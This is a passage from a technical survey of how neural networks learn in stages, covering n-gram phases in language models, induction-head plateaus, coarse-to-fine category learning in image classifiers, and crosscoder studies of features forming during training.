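*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 1,418 checkpoints. The researchers used the Pythia models, a set of GPT-2 models, and 18 small models they trained themselves, six each of three designs: a transformer, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). The three designs were trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers tested the models on nearly 78,000 words in sentences from the web, excluding sentences that occurred in the training data so that no model could have memorised them.

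In every family, the correlation between the model's log-probabilities and those of an n-gram model peaked first for n = 1, then for 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 small models correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, even between models of different designs. This makes it hard to attribute the sequence to attention, which Mamba and RWKV don't use. However, all 18 models were small and were trained for only 4,000 steps.

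The timing was less regular. Larger Pythia models generally went through the stages earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. The models trained on web text needed fewer steps than the Pythia models, although each of their steps covered only a quarter as many tokens.

A second analysis predicted each model's log-probabilities from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Together these explained up to 98 percent of the variance, the highest value for any model at any point in training. In each model the fit was best when the effect of word frequency was strongest, at between 86 and 98 percent, and it then dropped sharply, to little more than half in the largest models. The 98 percent figure therefore describes a model that has learned little beyond word frequencies and shouldn't be applied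 to a finished one.

Word frequency still influenced the models' predictions late in training. The models, especially the smaller ones, gave frequent words higher probabilities than the 5-gram model did.

### Is the order logically forced?

A sceptic could say that frequencies have to come first. Whenever a model's bigram predictions are right, their average over all contexts gives the right frequencies:

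$$\sum_i \pi_i\,P(j \mid i) = \pi_j$$

where $\pi_i$ is the frequency of symbol $i$. In the two-symbol language, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If "has learned the frequencies" means that the average prediction is right, no model can learn the transitions first, much as no classifier can label a robin correctly without also placing it among the birds.

This is a good objection to that criterion, but the experiments instead measured whether a model's predictions in *each* context resemble the word frequencies. A fully trained bigram model fails this test, because after B it predicts A with probability 0.3 rather than A's overall frequency of 0.75. The equation doesn't require a model's predictions to come close to the frequencies and then move away from them.

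Even so, a dip in the average divergence is weaker evidence of a unigram stage than it looks. The model with a separate score for each previous symbol has no meaningful unigram stage, but its predicted probability of A after A must pass through 0.75, the overall frequency of A, as it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Because A is the more common context, the model's average divergence from the frequencies falls from 0.19 bits to about 0.07 before rising to about 0.25.

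We can tell whether a model learns frequencies before pairs only where the two lead to different predictions, such as for the symbol after B. In ordinary text, the comma is one of the most common tokens but almost never follows another comma. At step 100, the sample that Chang and colleagues print from their model is a long string of commas, which a model that went straight from guessing to pairs would not produce.

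The objection is more serious for longer runs. A model could start from word frequencies and gradually mix in predictions from the full context, with no stage at which it uses only the previous token. Suppose the previous token accounts for half of what the frequencies miss, the token before that for a quarter, and everything earlier for the last quarter. Measured by squared distance, the mixture is closest to the bigram model when it is 50 percent full context, and closest to the trigram model at 75 percent. Its similarity to the bigram model therefore peaks before its similarity to the trigram model, which is the usual order, even though it learns from the whole context at once.

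A model at a true bigram stage would match the bigram predictions almost perfectly, whereas the mixture never gets closer than half of the original squared distance. The fit of 86 to 98 percent suggests a close match for word frequencies. The match is looser for longer runs. Chang and Bergen describe the move to bigrams as loose, and Chang and colleagues use the same word for the match with each n-gram model in turn. The evidence is therefore strong for a unigram stage and fairly good for a bigram stage, but the later peaks could reflect only a growing use of context.

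### Plateaus in models that count for themselves

Separate stages are much clearer in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated each training sequence from a *Markov chain*, a process like the two-symbol language above, but drew new transition probabilities for every sequence. Memorising pairs was therefore useless, and the model had to count within the current sequence.

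Suppose the sequence so far is AAABBBAABB. Half the symbols are A, so a unigram strategy predicts A and B equally. A bigram strategy looks only at what followed earlier Bs, which was B three times and A once. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one to each count:

$$P(\text{B after B}) = \frac{3+1}{4+2} \approx 0.67$$

A transformer can do this with two layers of attention. In the first, each position copies the symbol before it. In the second, the current position looks for earlier positions that hold a copy of its own symbol, and averages the symbols found there. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical *induction head*. (An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it.)

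With chains of two or three symbols, the loss dropped quickly to the unigram level, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped again to almost the best possible value. Attention was uniform at first and matched the two-layer recipe by the end. In a one-layer transformer, the loss never dropped a second time. When the task was to learn trigrams, a larger model went through four stages, first guessing all symbols equally, then using unigrams, then bigrams, and finally trigrams.

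Learning the easier unigram strategy first seems to have delayed the transformers in learning the better bigram strategy. Transformers trained on chains whose symbols were all equally frequent, so that counting single symbols was no better than guessing, learned the bigram strategy much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. In the texture experiments on images, by contrast, natural amplitudes helped a network find the higher-order patterns, so a low-order statistic can either speed up or slow down later learning.

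Edelman and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified model. In its first update, the second layer moves towards matching identical symbols, but the first layer gets no useful signal about looking one symbol back. The first layer mostly learns to look at the current position, which amounts to counting single symbols if the second layer is still nearly uniform. It gets a useful signal about looking one symbol back only after the second layer has begun to match symbols. Each layer's learning depends on the other's, as with the two weight tables of the linear network. However, the simplified model spent little or no time at the unigram solution, so it is uncertain how far this explanation applies to the full transformer.

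Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, looked at the plateaus themselves. The gradient of the loss for any weight $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j (\hat p_j - p_j)\,\frac{\partial \log \hat p_j}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the predicted probability of symbol $j$ and $p_j$ the true one. The first factor is the error, and the second is how much the prediction responds to the weight. If small changes in the weights cannot yet make the prediction depend on the previous symbol, the errors after different symbols get lumped together. In the two-symbol language, a model that always predicts A with probability 0.75 is 0.15 too low after A and 0.45 too high after B. Weighted by frequency, these errors are 0.1125 each and cancel exactly. The model is wrong nearly all the time, but no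 single weight gets a push in any direction.

Varre and colleagues proved that the same happens at every level. They constructed weights that make a simplified two-layer transformer compute bigrams when the task calls for trigrams or longer runs. With these weights, some heads in the first layer output nothing, and the second layer gives those heads no weight. Changing only the heads or only the second layer has no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. It is exactly zero only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights.

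In their experiment, a model with two heads in the first layer learned trigrams over five symbols. At the bigram plateau, both heads attended to the previous symbol. Then one head shifted to the symbol before that, and the loss dropped. Before the shift, the two heads resembled the duplicated units that let a wide network behave like a narrow one.

The proof explains why training slows down at these solutions, but not how it leaves them or why it reaches them in this order. Under certain assumptions, a solution that uses only the symbol two places back can also be nearly stationary. In this task it would be just as useful as the ordinary bigram solution, so the shape of the loss does not explain why the model learned to use the previous symbol first.

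The small transformers learned to count within a sequence, whereas Pythia's early stages involve word frequencies and word pairs learned from the whole training set and stored in the weights. Michaelov and colleagues cite research in which attention heads that count in context form only after a model has learned the n-grams of its training data, which agrees with the late second fall in the Pythia curves. The plateaus are therefore a well-understood example of learning in stages, but they do not directly explain the first thousand steps of a model trained on ordinary text.

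### Resembling n-grams and using them

A language model's correlation with an n-gram model doesn't show how it makes its predictions. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same surprisal for a token at two points in training, through frequency at one and something closer to reasoning at the other. An early fall in surprisal also doesn't always reflect learning. The researchers examined 122 tokens that seemed to be learned very early although a 5-gram model gave them very low probabilities. For most of these tokens, surprisal reached its lowest point within the first 1,000 steps, then rose and fluctuated for the rest of training. For nearly all of them, it stayed close to chance throughout.

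The tests on generated nonsense are harder to dismiss, because a model can do well on them only if it can predict from word frequencies or word pairs alone. Studies of the models' internals support the same conclusion. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study of OPT, another family of language models, that found neurons which respond to a few specific n-grams. They also cite later work by Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen that identified bigram circuits, the parts of a network that compute bigram predictions, in Pythia. These circuits last throughout training, though they seem to become less effective and less distinct. This suggests that later abilities build on the bigram predictions or compete with them, rather than simply replacing them.

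One result is harder to fit into a sequence of n-grams. Michaelov and colleagues measured how similar each word is in meaning to the words before it, using *word vectors*, lists of numbers that are close together for words with similar uses. Within the first 10 to 100 training steps, the models' log-probabilities were already correlated with this similarity. Do language models then learn something about meaning as early as they learn word frequencies?

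Part of the correlation comes from frequency. Similarity scores from one set of vectors correlated with word frequency at 0.67 to 0.69, probably because rare words get poorer vectors. Scores from the other set correlated at 0.34 to 0.35. But with both sets, similarity still had its own effect after the analysis controlled for frequency and 5-gram probability. This effect appeared during the unigram stage, before the effect of 5-grams began to rise, and lasted for the rest of training. The adjustment is only linear, so some influence of frequency may remain. Michaelov and colleagues also say there is no direct evidence yet that similarity causes the predictions.

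If the effect is real, it doesn't have to involve much understanding. "Doctor" makes "hospital" more likely a few words later, whatever comes between them, and a model can learn this from which words occur in the same passage. The theorem of Belrose and colleagues counts such separated pairs as second-order statistics, just like bigrams. They left these pairs out of their experiments because counting them would have taken too much memory, and n-gram models don't capture them either because they use only consecutive words. Language models may therefore learn more in their first few hundred steps than the familiar sequence from single words to pairs to longer runs.

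## Broad classes before narrow ones in image classifiers

The standard version of ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "tabby" and "goldfish", and has no label for "animal". Several studies nevertheless report that classifiers trained on such labels learn the broad categories first. Early in training, a network may mistake a tabby for a fox, but rarely for a teapot.

The narrow labels do contain information about the broad ones. Suppose the network gives the correct class $c$ a probability of $p(c)$, and all the classes in its superclass $s$ a combined probability of $p(s)$. The usual loss for classifiers then splits into two parts:

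$$-\ln p(c) = -\ln p(s) - \ln p(c \mid s)$$

The first part of the loss depends on finding the superclass and the second on finding the class within it, so a network has to learn both to bring the loss near zero. This doesn't require it to learn the superclasses first. If an untrained network gives all 1,000 classes the same probability, its loss is 6.91, and the division into animals, artefacts and everything else accounts for only 0.91 of that. A network that learns this division first gets the smaller reduction in loss first, as language models do when they learn word frequencies.

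### Broad accuracy that comes free

Since every right class brings the right superclass with it, accuracy on superclasses is never the lower of the two. Wrong answers widen the gap, because some of them land in the right superclass by luck. CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, has 20 superclasses of five classes each. If a network is right about the class 10 percent of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other 99 classes, four of which share the superclass, its accuracy on superclasses is

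$$0.10 + 0.90 \times \frac{4}{99} \approx 0.136$$

Only the excess over 13.6 percent is evidence that the network has learned anything about superclasses. A score of 30 percent would be strong evidence, since 22 percent of the errors would then be in the right superclass instead of 4 percent.

The correction is larger when the groups are few or unequal. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022) trained one network to recognise ten superclasses and another to recognise the 253 classes within them. The networks scored 96.52 and 71.18 percent, and the researchers concluded that most errors stay within a superclass. But the superclasses range from 6 to 116 classes, so a network with 71 percent accuracy on the classes would score about 79 percent on the superclasses even if its errors were random. Random errors would therefore produce about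 8 of the 25 points between the two scores. The rest probably reflects a real tendency to confuse classes within the same superclass, but both networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so the comparison is not evidence about learning order.

### Superclass and class accuracy during training

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, addressed the problem by comparing real superclasses with random ones. (A hypernym is a broader term, as "animal" is for "dog".) They took the real ones from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific and is the source of ImageNet's labels. The three real superclasses contained 522 classes of artefacts, 398 of animals and 80 others. For the random ones, they assigned the same 1,000 classes at random to three groups of the same sizes. At each stage of training, they checked whether the network's top answer for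 each picture belonged to the right group.

If $F$ is the accuracy on classes, the expected accuracy on the random groups is

$$R = F + (1-F)B, \qquad B = 0.522^2 + 0.398^2 + 0.080^2 \approx 0.44$$

where $B$ is the chance that a random answer falls in the right group. (For CIFAR-100, this formula gives 14.5 percent instead of 13.6, because it allows an error to land on the true class. With 1,000 classes the difference is negligible.) Rearranging gives $R - B = (1-B)F$, so the gain over chance on random groups rises in step with accuracy on the classes themselves. The random groups therefore show how fast a network would appear to learn three large groups if it were learning only individual classes.

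ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, was trained for 200 *epochs*, or passes through the training pictures. It reached 95 percent of its best accuracy on the real superclasses after 6 epochs and on the random groups after 64. Both thresholds are about 90 percent of the way from chance to the best score, so the comparison is fair. The real superclasses also had a clear lead in a smaller ResNet, a vision transformer and MobileNet-V3, a compact network designed for phones.

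Malashin and colleagues repeated the test with only the animal pictures, which they divided into 2 to 18 groups. The table shows how many epochs ResNet-50 needed to reach 95 percent of its best accuracy, and how many times longer it took on the random groups.

| Number of groups | WordNet groups | Random groups | Random ÷ WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 96 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 | 8.1 |
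| 7 | 20 | 109 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 | 2.4 |

The times for WordNet groups get longer as the groups get narrower, but part of the increase comes from defining the time as when the network reaches 95 percent of its best accuracy. That threshold is easier to reach with only two groups because guessing already gives a high score, so the times for random groups rise too. Between 8 and 18 groups, the time for random groups stays the same while the time for WordNet groups nearly doubles. At least over that range, the network takes longer to learn the narrower groups.

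A criterion based on errors gives a different result. When ResNet-50 reaches 95 percent of its best accuracy on the three superclasses, it still puts about 7 percent of pictures in the wrong one, three times its final error of 2.3 percent. Malashin and colleagues also plotted the ratio of each error to its final value. This ratio started much higher for the superclasses than for the classes, and the two ratios were equal after 10 to 20 epochs. So the network learns most of the broad distinction early, but not all of it.

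Using only the top answer probably underestimates how well the network distinguishes broad categories. If it gives "truck" a probability of 0.4 and cat, dog and horse 0.2 each, its top answer is a vehicle, even though the animals' probabilities add up to 0.6. Adding up the probabilities within each superclass would fix this and might make the early lead larger.

On CIFAR-100 the lead was smaller. Malashin and colleagues attribute this to the superclasses being small and loosely defined. Buses and trains, for example, are in one vehicle superclass and streetcars are in another, so a network that mistakes a streetcar for a bus also gets the superclass wrong. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) proposes a different grouping of the same 100 classes, and methods that look for narrow classes within broad ones did about equally well with either grouping. A measured lead for superclasses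 therefore depends partly on how the classes were grouped.

### Errors and representations

A *confusion matrix* counts how often a network gives each possible answer for each true class. If similar classes are listed next to each other, confusions between them appear as blocks along the diagonal. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) found that more than 98 percent of the errors made by trained ImageNet classifiers fell in two blocks, one of natural objects and one of artefacts. If the errors were random, only about half would fall in those blocks.

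The figure may somewhat overstate the grouping, because the researchers ordered the classes by similarity to bring out such blocks, although ordering them by WordNet category showed the same grouping. Malashin and colleagues' ResNet-50 misclassified 21 percent of pictures, and roughly one in nine of those errors put a picture in the wrong one of the three superclasses. Some of the difference may come from the third superclass, a mixture of plants, fungi, geological formations and other leftover classes.

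Alsallakh and colleagues also tracked the confusion matrix of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, during training. After one epoch, it showed a division between natural objects and artefacts. After the second, the division was sharper and smaller blocks had appeared within the two groups. By the end of training, the remaining errors were mostly within narrow groups. Malashin and colleagues also found blocks after the first epoch, but these had gaps, so WordNet only partly matched the early errors.

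Internal representations seem to develop in a similar order. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) compares pictures by how closely their losses rise and fall together when the weights are slightly disturbed. Maps of this similarity had no clear structure before training. Early checkpoints separated animals from objects, later ones had a distinct cluster of dogs, and finer groups followed. The maps are two-dimensional projections judged by eye, so they are weaker evidence than the accuracy curves. Malashin and colleagues measured the correlation between distances in the network's representations and distances in WordNet. In the top layers, it rose quickly during the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined.

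The two groups disagree about the role of the layers. Alsallakh and colleagues report that the early layers of AlexNet settled within two epochs, and that a linear classifier using only their activity could separate broad groups almost as well as the full network. This would explain why the network learns broad groups first, since they would need only the layers that settle first. But when Malashin and colleagues tried the same test on ResNet-50, no intermediate layer came close to the higher ones, even for superclasses. AlexNet is much shallower, which may account for the conflict. The explanation still can't be general, because ResNet-50 learned the superclasses early even though it needed its higher layers to separate them well.

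### Different networks learn the same pictures first

A result from a single ResNet-50 would mean little if the order of learning varied from one training run to the next. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) tested this for individual pictures by training 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random weights and recording which copies classified each picture correctly after each epoch. At every stage after the first few epochs, most pictures were classified correctly by almost all the networks or by almost none. If each network had been right half the time, independently of the others, nearly every picture would have been classified correctly by between 8 and 19 of them.

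To compare architectures, Hacohen and colleagues gave each picture a score: the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over training. A high score means that networks learn the picture early. Scores from two sets of ResNet-50 networks correlated at 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another deep convolutional network, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, although AlexNet made nearly twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

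The shared order depends on both the data and the method of learning. It disappeared when the researchers assigned labels at random and when they used artificial classes of striped patches that differed in orientation and colour, even though networks learned both training sets. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. So we can't explain the shared order by saying that some photographs are easy for any learner.

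This order is among individual pictures, and would exist even if networks learned classes one at a time without first learning superclasses. But it makes a coarse-to-fine order found in one network more likely to appear in others trained on the same data. Stretcu and colleagues found similar agreement between networks at the level of classes. To build their curriculum, they needed to know which classes a network treats as alike, and these similarities were mostly the same in three kinds of convolutional network, even after brief training on part of the data.

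### Meaning or appearance

Random groups control for the size of the superclasses, but not for how much their members look alike. Animals have fur, eyes and legs, and people tend to photograph them outdoors. A network that separates dissimilar pictures before similar ones would therefore learn WordNet's superclasses before random groups, even if the categories' meaning had no effect on learning.

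CIFAR-10 can't easily settle the question because appearance and meaning largely coincide in its classes. Stretcu and colleagues built a class tree from similarities in a trained network, and its top split separated vehicles from animals. Appearance and meaning coincide less in ImageNet. *Coarse-to-Fine* (2026) sorts ImageNet's classes into ten groups using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. On a measure of WordNet closeness with a maximum of 1, classes in the same group averaged 0.583 and classes in different groups 0.426. The CLIP and WordNet hierarchies are clearly related but far from identical, and they would probably match less well if CLIP had not learned from language.

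Alsallakh and colleagues found that the detectors for broad groups inside a trained network relied mostly on shape, pose and background. Combinations of shape and pose picked out birds, mammals and insects, while background helped to identify fish and geological formations. Some detectors that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because of a similar pose. No detector responded specifically to "devices", a category whose members share a purpose but have no common appearance.

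Colour mattered for some broad groups but not others. When the researchers converted the test pictures to greyscale, precision fell by 60 percent for fruit and 67 percent for dishes of food, and the network confused food with tableware, fungi and fish. The network thus relied a good deal on colour to recognise food, even though the category seems to be defined by what people eat. These results come from fully trained networks, which may rely on different cues from those they used after one epoch.

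Malashin and colleagues tested one visual explanation during training, that superclasses come first because a network can recognise them from blurred shapes. They found that early accuracy on superclasses depended on fine detail at least as much as accuracy on classes did. This is evidence against the blur explanation, but not against explanations based on other visual cues, such as colour or typical backgrounds. The sensitivity to means and covariances found early in training makes such cues plausible. That sensitivity could have appeared and disappeared before the first ImageNet checkpoint, since one epoch takes thousands of steps.

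A sharper test would group classes by appearance instead of meaning. It could pair whales with submarines and horses with bicycles, as in the kernel example, match the group sizes to those of "animal" and "vehicle", and score both groupings at the same checkpoints. If networks learned the look-alike groups first, the order would follow appearance, which seems the more likely outcome given the evidence above. The safest reading of the accuracy curves is that networks separate dissimilar classes before similar ones, and learn broad categories early to the extent that their members look alike.

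### Training on finer or coarser labels

Changing a network's training labels can also show how it represents broad categories. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified two-layer network trained on pictures that each have a feature common to their superclass and another specific to their class. For dogs, the common feature might be ear shape, and for poodles the specific one might be curly fur. The researchers proved that the network learns both kinds of feature when trained on class labels, but learns only the common ones well when trained on superclass labels. After superclass training, it therefore fails on pictures where the common features are missing, such as a close-up of fur.

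In this model, a network trained only on narrow labels also learns the broad features. If a superclass has five equally frequent classes, its common feature appears in five times as many pictures as the feature specific to each class. Malashin and colleagues suggest that networks learn superclasses first because detectors for common features are active more often and so learn faster. This argument is similar to the one for strong modes in linear networks. But Hong and colleagues' theorem is about accuracy after training, so it doesn't establish the order in which the features are learned.

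Whether narrow labels help with a broad task depends on how the classes are grouped. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) used the cat, dog, car and truck classes from CIFAR-10. They trained some small networks to choose between two groups and others to name all four classes, then added up the four-class networks' probabilities within each group. The four-class networks consistently did better when one group was cats and trucks and the other was dogs and cars, but never when the groups were animals and vehicles. In other experiments, narrow labels helped mainly when there were few training pictures relative to the number of weights.

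The researchers explain this by the distinctions each task requires. A network can separate vehicles from animals by their wheels or paws, so telling cats from dogs takes further learning. To sort mixed groups, such as cats and trucks from dogs and cars, it has to tell cats from dogs and cars from trucks anyway. A network can therefore learn "animal or vehicle" before the narrower distinctions, but it can hardly learn the mixed groups first.

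If networks learn superclasses quickly from narrow labels, adding superclass labels should make little difference in the long run. Malashin and colleagues report that extra loss terms for superclasses matter mainly in the early stages of training. But when Alsallakh and colleagues added branches to AlexNet that had to identify broad groups from the activity of intermediate layers, its error rate fell from 42.6 to 34.3 percent. The branches also gave those layers a more direct training signal, which older networks often lacked, so the improvement doesn't show that AlexNet had trouble learning superclasses.

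Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks on only 2 to 64 broad classes. They made these classes by splitting ImageNet pictures at the median along the main directions of variation in an existing network's representations, so each added direction doubled the number of classes. When they plotted the two main directions of one layer, four such groups overlapped in an AlexNet trained on all 1,000 classes but were clearly separate in a similar network trained on just those four. Mehta and Bonner conclude that the broad groups are present in the first network but do not organise it. The groups' presence is expected, because the researchers derived them from that network.

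Networks trained on as few as eight broad labels matched human judgements of similarity between objects better than the network trained on 1,000 classes, and they matched recordings from the visual areas of human and monkey brains at least as well. Keeping only the main directions of the 1,000-class network did not reproduce the match with brain activity, so training on broad labels does more than remove detail. The choice of groups also mattered. Networks trained on groups based on raw pixel values, which reflect properties like brightness and contrast, matched the brain recordings less well than an untrained network did.

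A classifier at an early checkpoint therefore differs from a network trained on broad labels. Both may separate animals from artefacts, but the early classifier is already being trained to tell one kind of dog from another. In ResNet-50, as in the linear network, the broad groups stood out most partway through training, so looking only at the finished network would understate how prominent they once were.

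## Broad and fine categories inside language models

Researchers have proposed two opposite accounts of how children learn grammatical categories. In one, children start with a few broad classes and make mistakes until they notice that words within a class behave differently from one another. In the other, they first learn to use verbs such as "kick" and "push" separately, then notice what they have in common, and gradually arrive at a general pattern for verbs that take an object.

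Early in training, a language model's predictions match the frequencies of words and word pairs. This match doesn't show whether the model has learned broad categories, because it could predict a noun after "the" either by treating all nouns alike or by memorising thousands of separate pairs.

### Word classes in an invented language

*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* tests the two accounts on its invented grammar of nested word groups. Every sentence has one word from each of four 40-word classes, M, N, P and Q, in that order, plus a filler word at the start or end so that position alone doesn't reveal the class. N, P and Q each split into halves, and a word from one half of N can precede only words from the matching halves of P and Q. The halves of P and Q split again, and a word from one quarter of P can precede only words from the matching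 quarter of Q.

By step 24,000, the vectors for the P and Q words had formed two clusters with no visible structure inside them. The clusters split into halves, and then into quarters, tens of thousands of steps later.

Those clusters came from a single model, so the researchers trained 100 more. They gave each model a sentence without its last word and added up the probabilities it gave to words in the correct class, the correct half of that class and the correct quarter. On average, the total for the class rose first, then the half, then the quarter. As with superclasses in image classifiers, part of this lead arises simply because broader categories contain more words. A model that has learned only that a Q word comes next, and spreads its probability evenly over all 40, gives 100 percent to the correct class, 50 percent to the correct half and 25 percent to the correct quarter.

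The models' mistakes are better evidence. At step 15,000, the 40 words that one model rated most likely were all Q words, but the four quarters were mixed together. Some words that had never followed these sentence openings in training ranked above words that had. A model that memorised individual continuations would have put the ten correct words on top first. The mistakes never involved N or P words, although those had also never followed these openings in training.

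This order makes sense because more of the sentence predicts the broader distinctions. The words from M, N and P predict that a Q word is coming, those from N and P predict which half it belongs to, and only the word from P predicts which quarter. In a table that links each earlier word to each possible last word, the squared singular values of the three distinctions are therefore in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. The linear theory would predict learning times in the ratio 0.58 to 0.71 to 1. The clusters appeared at steps 24,000, 69,000 and 134,000, a ratio of 0.18 to 0.51 to 1. The theory predicts the order correctly but not the spacing, which is unsurprising because the earlier words are correlated with each other and the model isn't linear.

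The researchers found the same learning order in six versions of the grammar that arranged M, N and P differently. But their models are very small, with one layer, one attention head and only four numbers per word. Such a model might group words only because it is too small to represent them separately.

### Groups that appear and then fade

Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because in another set of experiments the larger models formed the clearest groups. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, started from a theory that predicts that broad categories should eventually disappear. If a classifier has equally common labels and trains long after it gets every training example right, its last layer tends towards *neural collapse*. All examples with the same label end up at a single point, and the points for different labels are equally far apart,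 like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three labels or a regular tetrahedron for four. For $K$ labels, the angle between any two points, seen from their common centre, satisfies

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

A fully collapsed classifier therefore places cars as far from trucks as from dogs.

The theory is relevant to language models because a long passage of text almost never occurs twice, so each long context in the training data has just one correct next token, as a picture has one label. The last layer should then not encode what two contexts have in common. Yet trained language models do encode, for instance, that "Mary broke the" should be followed by a word for something rigid and inanimate.

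Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on 800 examples. Each consisted of an arbitrary number, a shade of a colour and a variant of a shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The answer was one of eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. "Red circle" and "red square" were separate tokens, so the labels themselves did not show that both are red.

The researchers then measured how similar the model's representations were for each pair of the 800 examples and compared the results with two templates. One template counts the attributes two examples share, and the other records only whether they have the same label. After 30 passes through the data, the representations closely matched the first template, with correlations near 1 for some models. By 10,000 passes, they had moved towards the second. The largest models had the closest match to the first template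 at the early stage and to the second at the later stage.

The two templates overlap because examples with the same label also share both attributes. One pair in eight shares both, half share one and three in eight share none. Given these proportions, even a perfectly collapsed network would have a correlation of 5/7, or 0.71, with the shared-attribute template. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels. The extra similarity between examples that share one attribute, such as red circles and red squares, still rose early and fell later.

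They reproduced this rise and fall in a much simpler model, which adds up one vector per input word and rescales the sum to a fixed length. "Dark red" occurs with all four red labels, so the first training step moves its vector towards all four. The vector for "light red" gets nearly the same push, so the two vectors become alike even though the plain word "red" is never an input. They proved that the first step favours grouping by shared attributes, given certain assumptions about the starting weights, and that the best possible solution is the collapsed one. The proofs don't cover how training gets from the first step to that solution. Without the rescaling, the groups would survive to the end of training, so whether they fade depends partly on the model's design.

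Two further tasks were closer to language. In one, the classes of the subject and verb together determined the class of the object, and the 100 combinations occurred with unequal frequency. In the other, a tree structure determined which earlier word mattered. The groups again stood out early, but in the tree task they were still faintly visible after 10,000 passes, especially in narrow models.

In these experiments, the broad colour groups were most prominent early in training, like the split between animals and plants in the four-item linear network, but this doesn't establish that the models learned colours before individual labels. The shared-attribute template requires examples with the same label to be more alike than examples that share only a colour, so the labels must already have been distinct when the models matched it after 30 passes.

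It is also doubtful whether the fading applies to ordinary language models, which typically don't train on the same text repeatedly. They may never train long enough on any one context for the groups to disappear. Even in the colour-and-shape task, the groups could remain visible in earlier layers after they had weakened in the last one.

### Features in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of its categories, so researchers have to find out what a model represents before they can ask when it began to do so. One tool for this is a *crosscoder*, a small network that rewrites the activity of several checkpoints as a combination of a few features from one shared list. Each feature has its own direction at every checkpoint, and the length of that direction indicates how strongly the feature is present there. In symbols,

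$$a^{\theta}(x) \approx b^{\theta} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i^{\theta}$$

where $a^{\theta}(x)$ is the activity of checkpoint $\theta$ at token $x$, $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is at that token, $w_i^{\theta}$ is the feature's direction and $b^{\theta}$ is a constant. Because $f_i(x)$ is shared by all the checkpoints, the length of $w_i^{\theta}$ traces one feature through training.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the random starting weights, dipped around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, when the models had largely finished matching the frequencies of words and word pairs. Most of these later features persisted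 for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. The step at which they began to form is approximate because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

In a study by Ge and colleagues, the features that formed later were, if anything, broader than the earlier ones. The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.31, which leaves about 90 percent of the variation in timing unexplained. Complexity on this scale is closer to breadth than to fineness. A feature that responds to a single word gets a 1, one that responds to synonyms or to words of the same class gets a 2, and one that unites diverse contexts under a common theme gets a 5. A feature for the word "canary" would thus score lower than one for animals in general.

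Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found a similar trend among features that help a model choose the right form of a verb. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the feature were switched off. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect,

$$R_c = \frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{c'}|E_{c'}|}$$

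where $E_c$ is the effect at checkpoint $c$. The table shows some of their examples from a Pythia model with a billion weights. The three checkpoints correspond to roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000.

| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
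| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

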